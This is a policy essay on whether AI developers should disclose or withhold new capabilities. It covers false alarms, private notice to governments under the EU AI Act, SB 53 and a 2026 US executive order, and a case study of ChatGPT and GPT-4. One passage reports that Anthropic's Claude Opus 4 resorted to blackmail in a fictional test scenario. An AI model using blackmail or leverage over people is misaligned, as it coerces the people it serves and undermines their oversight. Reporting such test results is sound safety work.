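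*GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that disappointment with GPT-5 gave policymakers false comfort. Shortly after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that this might be the "best case scenario for AI" and described AGI as overhyped. Yet GPT-5 was roughly on the existing trend in tests by METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete.

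In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, a researcher who had worked on the model explained that OpenAI used about 100 times more computing power for the main stage of training with GPT-3, and again with GPT-4, but not with GPT-5. Partly because of the model's name, some people expected another hundredfold increase and took the modest improvement as a sign that progress was slowing.

There is little evidence that this affected policy. Sacks's remark shows what one official thought that week, and he may have thought the same before the launch. More silence probably would not have helped, either. OpenAI promoted GPT-5's abilities heavily but did not disclose its training compute, the figure that would have corrected the misunderstanding. The case supports disclosing more data and advertising less.

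### Panic and false alarms

Another reason for silence is the fear that people will panic. Palladium's *The Myth of Panic* (2021) describes how disaster films have repeated this idea since *Panic in the Streets* (1950), in which officials try to stop an outbreak in New Orleans without letting the city or the press find out. Such films present a frightened public as more dangerous than the disaster.

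Research on real disasters doesn't support the fear that the public will panic. Lee Clarke (2003), in *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events*, concluded from years of disaster research that panic is "quite rare", at least in the United States. Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, reviewed research and theories about panic, including their own work on the 2001 anthrax attacks, and suggested that researchers should look at people in power as well as the public. Elites can panic, cause a panic, or fear that the public will panic.

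Clarke and Chess didn't try to estimate how often each of these happens, and they called their argument "evocative, not definitive". They also discuss how hard it is to tell whether a panic has occurred. Their research is a good reason to doubt that panic is the normal response to bad news, but it doesn't give a probability of panic after an AI announcement.

The setting also differs, because someone in a disaster typically faces a physical danger in a particular place and has to act soon. News of a powerful model is more likely to affect what people invest in, what they study and which laws they support. These decisions take longer, and a few executives, investors and officials make many of the important ones. The idea that elites can panic therefore seems more relevant to AI than the finding that crowds rarely do. The reaction of markets and governments to Claude Mythos in 2026 is a more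 direct test, as is research on policy overreaction.

A false alarm can also do harm without causing panic, by making people take the next warning less seriously. Evidence from weather warnings is mixed. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of earlier tornado warnings in the area that had proved false. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. The study was observational, so other differences between places could explain part of the effect. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people in the Carolinas who had received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, and found that an unnecessary order for the first had little influence on decisions about the second.

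False alarms about AI could do more or less damage than false tornado warnings. People in tornado country get many warnings and usually learn within hours whether each was right. Warnings about AI are fewer and vaguer, and experts may still disagree years later about whether one was false, as they do about GPT-2. A vague warning is hard to disprove but also easy to dismiss. At most, the two weather studies support making warnings more accurate and specific, not hiding a danger altogether.

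Alarm could also discourage developers from being honest. In May 2025 Anthropic published test results in which its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario. Fortune (2025) suggested that the backlash might lead other companies to reveal less about their own models. This is plausible, but the article's examples don't demonstrate it. OpenAI had drawn criticism for releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card, but that was in April, a month before Anthropic published its results.

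### Commercial motives

All of these arguments rely on developers to judge when silence is good for the public, and developers have money at stake either way. Silence can keep their methods and plans from competitors, while hype brings in customers and investors. Bloomberg Government credited Altman's claims about AGI with driving unprecedented investment, media attention and national policy debates. A company can stay silent when disclosure would help its rivals, speak up when it needs to raise money, and justify both as good for the public.

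The timing of an announcement is poor evidence of its motive. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical commentary, notes that Anthropic had a binding commitment when it was valued at $183 billion and had dropped it by the time it was valued at $380 billion. The commentary still declines to call the company's warnings marketing, because intentions are "the one thing a timeline cannot show you". Defenders of silence can't infer motive from timing either. When a company spends six months on safety tests before a launch, outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for safety and how much was for finishing the product.

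Anthropic's delay of Claude is better evidence than most because, by Perrigo's estimate, it likely cost the company billions of dollars. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that involve some loss to whoever makes them, which makes them more credible than talk that involves none. But Anthropic also gained from the delay. Perrigo found that many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company put safety above money, and this reputation has helped to distinguish Anthropic from its rivals.

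Even if OpenAI's motive was sincere, that wouldn't show that its silence benefited the public. Outsiders would need to know what rivals did differently because of the silence. OpenAI's forecasters worked from specific indicators of acceleration in 2023. If OpenAI published those indicators and the forecasters' predictions, anyone could compare them with what other companies did after GPT-4 came out.

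## The case for warning governments and defenders first

Some people can do much more with an early warning than others. A company that maintains an operating system can fix its security flaws before criminals get a model that finds them, while most of its users can only wait for the update. Supporters of a middle position therefore want developers to tell governments, testers and defenders about a dangerous capability as soon as they find it, and to tell the public later or in less detail.

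### How private notice works

Computer security already works roughly this way. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the program's maker first, gives it a deadline (often 90 days), and then publishes. The maker gets time to repair the flaw but can't keep it secret indefinitely.

Suppose an AI developer discovers in January that its new model is very good at hacking. It tells the government on 1 February, gives software companies access on 1 March, and announces and releases the model on 1 June. The government gets four months' notice, the software companies get three, and everyone else gets none. If the developer had announced the capability publicly on 1 February, everyone would have had four months. Rivals and criminals would also have learned that such a model was possible, though they couldn't have used it.

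Private notice addresses part of the case for silence. Rivals hear less, so they have less reason to speed up, and testers can check a developer's claims before they become headlines. In the earlier example, a quick test flagged 42 dangerous abilities, of which only 18 were real. The developer could report all 42 to government testers at once and publish only the 22 that the better test confirmed. Defenders would start work on the 18 real dangers without delay, and the public would hear far fewer false alarms.

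The main alternative is for developers to report publicly what their internal models can do, while withholding their methods and the models' weights (the parameters needed to run a copy). This helps people who need to know that a capability exists but don't need to use it, such as legislators, or workers deciding whether to retrain. It helps a software company less, because test scores don't reveal the flaws in the company's own software.

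A developer could give software companies access to the model and publish its score on the same day. The case for delay therefore depends on whether news of a capability is harmful in itself. For most capabilities, it probably does little harm beyond encouraging rivals. Delay is easier to justify when the news would help attackers, for example if a skilled attacker could reproduce a new technique after learning that it exists.

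### Existing arrangements

The European Union, California and the US federal government each have a system for getting early information from developers.

| Arrangement | What triggers notice | Who receives it | When | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of the company knowing that it will | A list of models, with no publication deadline |
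| California's SB 53 | The calendar | State Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The company's general safety framework, but not these summaries |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability above a classified threshold, if the developer takes part | Federal agencies, then "trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before the partners get access | Nothing required |

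Only the EU, through its AI Act, requires companies to give notice because of the size of a training run itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, a company must send the Commission the information needed to show that its model has met the condition for notice. The company can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate unreported models as posing systemic risk.

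The two-week notice period can start before training does. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the EU's reasoning that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate the computing power up front, so they can know in advance that a model will cross the threshold. Suppose a company plans a 100-day run that will use 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady rate. The run crosses the 10²⁵ threshold on day 25, and a notice period starting then would end on day 39. But if the company committed the chips 30 days before the run, it already knew by then that the model would cross the threshold, so its deadline falls 16 days before training begins.

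Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, confirms that a company may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training a model. This partly answers Ord, who read the Act as requiring oversight only after deployment. The Commission could learn of a planned large training run months before anyone can test the resulting model. However, EUbusiness describes the Act's duties as falling on companies that place models on the EU market. A company that never intends to sell a model in Europe could probably argue that it has nothing to report.

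The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission must keep a public list of the models with systemic risk, but it also has to protect trade secrets, so the list need not include any model's training compute.

Of the three, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses internal deployment most directly. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ FLOP. These developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of these models.

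Reporting on a fixed schedule delays warnings about unexpected capabilities, though. If a company reports every 90 days and discovers a capability at a random point in between, the state waits 45 days on average to hear about it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* explains that SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents faster, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But those deadlines don't cover a new capability that hasn't yet caused an incident. New York's RAISE Act also provides for confidential quarterly summaries.

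*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, gave US agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework concerns only hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model and works with officials to choose the trusted partners that will get it next.

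The 30 days in the order come before release to the trusted partners, though people often describe them as notice before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum and no interval between the partners' access and the public's. A developer could give the government a month and the partners another two months, or give each of them a day, and either would be consistent with the order.

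It is also unclear how voluntary the system is. The order states that its provisions on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing. But Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, a legal commentary, suggests that taking part may be close to mandatory in practice, because companies that decline could face national security scrutiny and reputational damage. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* goes further and calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

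Events that June support the critics. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the federal government had vetted, under pressure from the administration.

### Public reports about internal models

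None of the three arrangements gives the public a timely account of what unreleased models can do. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for a 2026 workshop, Jacob Charnock and three colleagues tried to work out what such an account should contain. They point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

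They focus on models that do "privileged" work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use them. Their list of disclosures covers the models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If a company will only answer a few questions, they would start with these:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
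- Broadly, how do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The second question matters most for warning time. A truthful answer would reveal a large gap in, say, hacking ability without giving away how the company produced it.

Charnock and colleagues want companies to report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The first trigger would remove the 45-day average wait if companies recognise significant changes. The public would get a summary, and regulators and trusted outside evaluators would get the details. For some facts, they suggest telling auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, as in the middle position.

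They acknowledge that if a company revealed it had moved a lot of computing power to internal research, its rivals might feel pressure to do the same, so this figure could go to regulators alone. Their proposal doesn't solve the problem of verification, because a company could understate what its models do and a reader of the report couldn't tell. They note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, which is a better check than a written summary.

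An earlier proposal relied more on the public. In October 2024, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. They wanted companies to tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, and to publish their safety cases and the goals and principles they train their models to follow. They also called for legal protection for whistleblowers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for California's governor, similarly recommends a "trust but verify" approach that combines public reporting with outside evaluation and whistleblower protection.

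Ball has also supported private notice. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, reports that in 2026 Ball and Kevin Frazier suggested that companies share models with materially new capabilities with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, a few weeks before public release. This wouldn't need a new law. A company could both announce a capability publicly as soon as it saw it and give CAISI the model before anyone else.

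Companies already publish a little about their internal AI. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI has described using Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic has reported that its staff were on average four times as productive when they used Claude Mythos Preview.

If companies regularly published a productivity figure like Anthropic's, outsiders could follow the trend in automated research, where Stix and colleagues feared that progress would disappear from view. A single figure is much less useful as a warning, especially when it comes from the company itself. If reporting is voluntary, a company can also stop when the next figure is alarming.

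### Leaks and insiders

A secret gets harder to keep as more people share it. If each organisation that knows has an independent chance p of leaking in a given month, the chance of at least one leak among n organisations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each warned organisation independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a given month, a group of 12 has about a 6% chance of a leak that month, and a group of 100 has about 39%. Over three months, the larger group's chance rises to about 78%. The 0.5% is an invented figure used to illustrate the trade-off. Warning more organisations protects more people, but the information is likely to stay private for less time.

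Leaks have happened. OpenAI's confirmation about GPT-5.6 followed media reports, and journalists soon learned of a private government briefing for bank chiefs in April 2026. In both cases the press learned that something was happening, which mostly defeats the aim of avoiding hype. A leaked list of unrepaired software flaws would be far more dangerous, because attackers could use it immediately. Private notice can therefore still serve its main purpose if the press learns that something is happening but not what the flaws are.

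Warning some groups first means withholding the warning from others. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that the large AI companies have read the federal framework while the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its releases around them, while its smaller competitors have to guess.

The same problem affects defenders. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes a government index of emails and a letter that told AI companies which trusted partners could have a model early. According to the index, the partners came from confidential customer lists. If so, an organisation that wasn't already a customer of a leading AI company presumably had little chance of being chosen. Trump's order tells officials to make it easier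 for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". But these are the sort of organisations least likely to be on a list of an AI company's important customers.

Supporters of private notice can reply that a small utility doesn't need the model if the company that makes its software has it, because the company's repairs reach all its users. This is a good reply for widely used software with an active maintainer, but a weaker one for old or custom-built systems, whose owners have to find and fix the flaws themselves.

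### Secrecy inside government

Private notice lets officials decide what the public learns, and they may be no more open than the companies. Kokotajlo had worried about a White House that helps a company conceal its progress. Events in 2026 were milder, but the government became more secretive as it learned more. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to the Commerce Department's AI evaluation body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. If that account is right, the public lost a source of independent test results in the same month that the government arranged to see more models.

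The framework followed the same pattern. The White House met its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts.

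In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce the key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government's letter, dated 30 October, withheld all 60 pages of the 30 records it covered. Those records were the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cited as the record on its legal authority, and the 28 messages about trusted partners. The government's grounds included national security, confidential business information and the privacy of presidential deliberations. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether those grounds hold.

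The index alone shows that the messages about partners run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were approving early access more than a month before they finished the framework. Private notice was evidently in use, but outsiders can't tell how many models it covered or how long anyone had them.

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Spies could use a list of trusted partners to choose whom to hack for access to an unreleased model, and a developer could use a published benchmark to train a model to score just below the threshold. It's harder to see why the public can't know the basic rules of a voluntary programme. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* called the decision to classify the details "egregious", partly because most employees of AI companies lack security clearance and so couldn't learn how the system affects their work.

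Better procedure could fix part of the problem. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay by Ovais Rehman Shah on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, starts from the April bank briefing, which left no written record. Shah argues that a private warning has legal consequences even without one. If a bank is later attacked, shareholders could accuse its directors of ignoring a red flag, investors could claim that it failed to disclose a material risk, and the Federal Trade Commission could call its security unreasonable given what it knew. Without a record, neither side could easily show what the bank had been told.

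Shah wants regulators to issue joint guidance that would:

- describe in advance the conditions that justify a private briefing, such as credible evidence that a model is far better than earlier ones at finding or exploiting flaws;
- specify who must attend, including large banks and major energy and healthcare organisations;
- require the agencies to send attendees a written summary within a fixed period;
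- require attendees to pass the summary to their board's risk committee and document their response.

Regulators may prefer to leave no record, because courts can demand documents and because a written warning limits what an agency can do later. Shah replies that the bank chiefs' lawyers are already writing their own versions of what the meeting required, and the agencies can't correct them.

These rules would make private notice fairer to its recipients and extend it beyond banking. Everyone else would still learn nothing, since the summaries could stay confidential and Shah's plan requires no public disclosure. The publication deadline used in software security addresses this problem, but neither the executive order nor Shah's plan includes one. Officials could set a deadline for each private warning and extend it if defenders showed they needed more time to finish repairs.

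## Whether secrecy caused the ChatGPT shock

ChatGPT is the standard example of AI taking the world by surprise. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 with little publicity, and it gained more than a million users in under a week. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Most of the technology had already been on sale for months before the release, so the surprise is not strong evidence that secrecy reduces the time society has to prepare.

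### What was public before the launch

In 2020, OpenAI published enough about GPT-3 for anyone to work out its training compute. In January 2022 it released InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow instructions with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the language model then learns to give answers that the second model scores highly.

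ChatGPT came from the same process. OpenAI said in its launch post that it had added conversations to the InstructGPT data and started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year. The post described the method in some detail but did not give the model's size or training compute.

Developers could already pay to use a GPT-3.5 model called text-davinci-002, which the model directory FindAIList dates to March 2022. Its name did not show that it belonged to a new generation. In December, AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) still described text-davinci-002 as a GPT-3 model and noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5.

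| Information | Who had it before 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3's size and training compute | Anyone |
| What a GPT-3.5 model could do | Any developer who paid to use one |
| GPT-3.5's training compute | OpenAI |
| The chat version of GPT-3.5 | OpenAI and its testers |
| The finished GPT-4 | OpenAI and a small number of outsiders |

Other companies had chatbots too. Anthropic had not released Claude, but DeepMind had described a comparable system in a research paper in September 2022. *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*, an online overview, quotes DeepMind's warning that the rules it had trained the system to follow needed "substantial expansion and refinement before real-world usage". So a specialist who read the papers and paid for access that autumn could have known roughly what ChatGPT would be able to do.

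### What its makers expected

The best account of the launch is *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), based on interviews for MIT Technology Review with four of the people who built it, about three months afterwards. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said the same basic models had been available for "almost a year" (about ten months from InstructGPT, or eight from text-davinci-002) on the company's API, a paid service that lets programmers connect their software to a model. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, said ChatGPT didn't differ substantially from the earlier models in raw ability on standard benchmarks, but was more accessible and usable.

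None of the four had expected such a response. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, had thought ChatGPT was unlikely to succeed because so many general-purpose chatbots had already failed, although private testing suggested people might enjoy this one. Leike still didn't understand why it had spread so fast. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said people who spend so much time on the models forget how surprising the models can be to everyone else.

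All four worked for OpenAI and were speaking with hindsight. They also had a reason to play down how new ChatGPT was, because the company had prepared for its release much as it had for earlier models, and that would look careless if ChatGPT had been a big advance.

Their account is still believable, for two reasons. Outsiders had access to both ChatGPT and the earlier models, so they could have exposed a false claim about benchmarks. Also, *GPT-4*, OpenAI's announcement of the next model, reports that RLHF doesn't improve exam performance and lowers it unless developers work to prevent this. More RLHF would therefore have changed the way GPT-3.5 answered people much more than its knowledge.

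The model released as ChatGPT on 30 November was better at conversation than the earlier API models, and anyone could use it for free in a web browser. The amount of computing behind the underlying model had not changed, so hidden scale explains very little of why ChatGPT caused a sensation when the API models hadn't.

Secrecy may have contributed indirectly to the shock. Someone who had last read about AI when GPT-3 came out saw more than two years of progress at once, and OpenAI hadn't publicized the step to GPT-3.5. But publishing the training compute in March 2022 would probably not have changed this. GPT-3's figures had been public since 2020, and legislators and teachers hadn't rushed to prepare.

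It's harder to tell how much each of the three changes contributed. Fedus said the conversational data had a "big positive impact", but nobody ran the obvious experiments, such as charging for ChatGPT at launch or offering text-davinci-002 in a free chat window. Nearly all of the surprise probably came from a free chatbot that was pleasant to use, and only a little from anything OpenAI had hidden.

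This weakens ChatGPT as an example of harmful secrecy, but it supports another of the critics' claims, that people change their minds about AI mostly when they can see or try it. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, had given AI tutorials in Washington for years, usually to a few congressional aides. After ChatGPT, lawmakers and their staff packed the room, according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*, a reprint of a December 2023 New York Times report.

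Most of the people affected got no notice, even though the underlying technology was public. A typical teacher learned about ChatGPT no earlier than the students did. OpenAI had tested earlier versions with outsiders for a few months, so it could have announced the chatbot during the tests and given schools part of the autumn to prepare. But OpenAI expected modest interest, so it had little reason to warn schools, which would have had little reason to act on a warning.

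### GPT-4's hidden period

GPT-4 is a much better example of secrecy. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. The company didn't give the exact day that training ended, but the hidden period must fall between these limits:

1 August 2022 to 14 March 2023 = 225 days

31 August 2022 to 14 March 2023 = 195 days

OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on GPT-4 and its deployment plan "since early August", so the true figure is probably near the upper limit of about seven months. ChatGPT, which amazed people that December, came out 104 days before GPT-4 and ran on a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

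Outsiders expected GPT-4. AIwire's report on ChatGPT began by describing the world as waiting for it. But they didn't know that OpenAI had finished it, and they had no measurements of what it could do. They couldn't have known, for example, how far it would outscore GPT-3.5 on a simulated bar exam.

Some outsiders did know more. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. The earliest recruits had up to seven months' private notice, but OpenAI wanted them to find flaws in the model, not to prepare their professions for it. OpenAI also acknowledged that the experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries.

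By early 2023, members of the public were using GPT-4 without being told. Microsoft had launched a chatbot for its search engine, Bing, and many people suspected that it ran on the unannounced model. OpenAI said only that Bing used one of its "next-generation models". Microsoft confirmed this was GPT-4 on the day the model came out.

GPT-4 was a larger advance in ability than ChatGPT, and OpenAI had hidden it for longer than the chat version of GPT-3.5. But OpenAI noted that the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be subtle in casual conversation and appeared mainly on harder tasks. The size of the public reaction is therefore a poor guide to how much a company has been hiding. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since ChatGPT came first and made GPT-4 somewhat less novel to the public.

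### What policymakers could have done with seven months

OpenAI spent about six months of this period on safety work, so releasing GPT-4 in August would have meant skipping most of it. But the company could have published early test scores while keeping the model private. One reason not to is that impressive scores might have encouraged rivals and added to the acceleration that OpenAI's forecasters worried about.

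Schools could probably have gained most from an earlier warning, because an education department can understand a model's exam results without knowing anything about AI. A department that saw those results in September 2022 would have had the autumn term to decide which homework still made sense before students had a free chatbot.

Data protection authorities could have asked OpenAI where its training data came from, and how it handled users' conversations, before millions of people were using its products.

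European Union member states were settling their common position on the AI Act that autumn. In Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023), Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of the European Parliament who was co-leading its work on the law, recalled that governments had then thought it too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. GPT-4's scores would have been a good argument against waiting. But the EU didn't adopt the final law until 2024, so its legislators had more than a year after GPT-4's release to take it into account. The hidden period may have made their first draft worse, but it probably didn't stop them from regulating these models.

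All of this assumes that officials would have acted on a set of scores. Their record with the information they already had gives some reason to doubt it.

### How governments and schools reacted

The best-known reactions in the months after ChatGPT's release don't have much in common, and one had little to do with ChatGPT, though people often describe the period as a panic.

| Reaction | Date | Time after ChatGPT's launch | Judgement |
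|---|---|---|---|
| EU Council's position on the AI Act | 6 December 2022 | 6 days | Ordinary lawmaking |
| New York City schools' ban | January to May 2023 | 5 weeks | Mild panic |
| Open letter calling for a pause | 22 March 2023 | 16 weeks | Attempted correction |
| Italy's temporary ban | 31 March to 28 April 2023 | 17 weeks | Correction, abruptly imposed |
| European Parliament's changes to the AI Act | 14 June 2023 | 28 weeks | Correction |

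The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, was not responding to ChatGPT when it adopted its position on the AI Act soon after the launch. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022) reported in mid-November that ambassadors would consider the text on the 18th and ministers would meet on 6 December. The ambassadors approved it on schedule, 12 days before anyone outside OpenAI's testing programme could use ChatGPT. *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the position as the end of months of internal negotiations.

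The reaction closest to panic came from New York City's schools. In January 2023 the city's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices, citing worries about cheating and the accuracy of its answers. Students could still use ChatGPT at home or on their phones, so the block did little to prevent cheating on homework. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy and wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students and teachers. But the block was easy to impose and reverse, and individual schools could ask for an exemption. Officials had received no notice and were in the middle of a school year, so blocking the website while they worked out what to do was a defensible choice.

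The pause letter responded more to GPT-4 than to ChatGPT. OpenAI had announced GPT-4 eight days before the letter's date. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. AP reported in May 2023 that Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the technology leaders calling for the pause. The request was non-binding, and no major lab stopped. Its tone was alarmed, but "panic" seems too strong for a request that was specific and limited in time. The letter also shows how secrecy can obstruct a response. OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company could turn "more powerful than GPT-4" into a number of operations and check whether a lab had exceeded it.

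At the end of March, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a leak exposed some users' information. The authority also questioned OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data and objected to the lack of an age check. The order looked like an overreaction because it took effect before the authority had finished its investigation. It can also be seen as a correction, because the authority was enforcing an existing privacy law, named particular faults, and let ChatGPT return about four weeks later, once OpenAI had made changes. Earlier contact with the company might have produced the same changes without a ban.

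The European Parliament's response was the most important and one of the slowest. In an interview published on 10 March, more than three months after ChatGPT's launch, Tudorache was still explaining why the negotiations were so difficult (Visser, 2023). According to European Newsroom's *Regulating the unknown*, the political groups reached a provisional agreement on 28 April that focused on foundation models such as those behind ChatGPT.

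In the last stage, the groups settled the details within about a week, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, and Tudorache said he was "positively surprised" by how easily they had agreed. They turned down at least one drastic idea, which is some evidence that they didn't agree quickly out of panic. Axel Voss, a conservative member, wanted to make companies ask rights holders for permission before using their data, and the others rejected this as too restrictive.

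Parliament approved its text on 14 June. The text required developers of foundation models to assess risks and disclose their use of copyrighted training data, among other things, but did not treat every general-purpose model as "high-risk", the category of permitted products with the strictest duties. Negotiations with the governments lasted until 8 December, when a 36-hour session ended in a deal. Parliament passed the final law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT came out, so legislators had plenty of time to reconsider them.

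### Whether ChatGPT caught the EU off guard

AP reported that AI's rapid rise had caught EU officials "off guard". The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, after three years of expert advice. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely mentioned models that can do many tasks. Tudorache said that ChatGPT had revealed a "blind spot" and quickly removed any remaining doubts about the need for rules on such models.

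Risto Uuk, who heads European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, disputes this history. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, agrees that the Commission's draft had a hole but argues that people spotted it early and that the EU filled it step by step:

- In August 2021, the institute and others told the Commission that its draft had no answer to general-purpose AI.
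- In November 2021, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that such systems might need separate treatment.
- During 2022, France took over the chair and proposed specific rules for them.
- In late 2022, the member states agreed that providers of these systems should have some obligations.
- In 2023, Parliament added its rules for foundation models and negotiated the final version with the governments.

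Uuk isn't neutral, since he helped shape these provisions and his employer gave one of the early warnings. But other evidence supports the sequence. The ambassadors' agreement predates ChatGPT. Tudorache, the source of the "blind spot" remark, had argued before the launch that the law must cover general-purpose models. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who advised the Commission, says he sent 20 pages of comments on a draft, and that the draft's list of high-risk uses left out most AI systems.

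OpenAI had also been talking to the EU. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) used documents from freedom of information requests to show that three employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. In September the company sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself". In the paper, the company also objected to an amendment that would have classed AI as high-risk if its text or images could falsely pass as authentic human work.

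At least two months before ChatGPT's release, officials were debating machine-written text that could pass for a person's. They knew what kind of system produced such text, who made it and why it fitted badly into their law. Neither they nor OpenAI knew how popular ChatGPT would become.

However, OpenAI was selective in what it told officials. A Commission source told Perrigo that the company's staff had not explained in June what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI used GPT-3 as the example when making its case, although it had finished GPT-4 the month before. Nothing in Perrigo's account suggests that it told the officials about GPT-4. They were considering whether the company's models were risky based on one that was more than two years old.

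Uuk's version also makes the Council's position sound firmer than it was. According to the Council's announcement, *Council of EU* (Council of the EU, 2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems only after the Commission had consulted, assessed the impact and passed a further measure specifying how. Governments had therefore recognised the problem but postponed deciding how to regulate it. This is consistent with Tudorache's memory that they thought it too early to regulate.

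The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Uuk writes that ChatGPT made an already known gap "politically impossible to ignore". If that's right, the EU had the relevant facts before the launch but lacked urgency until ChatGPT created it. Legislators can truthfully say that the launch surprised them, even though several people had told them what was missing.

The good timing was partly luck. Berkman Klein Center (2023) calls it fortunate that ChatGPT arrived while Parliament was still deliberating, because members could add new provisions to a bill already before them. If OpenAI had kept the chatbot private until the summer of 2024, the EU might already have passed a law close to the Council's version. It would then have had to rely on the Commission's further measure or start amending an act it had only just adopted. If OpenAI had instead released GPT-3.5 with a free chat window in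 March 2022, governments would have had eight months of public experience with it before they settled their position.

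## Whether the size of a training run foretells a capability jump

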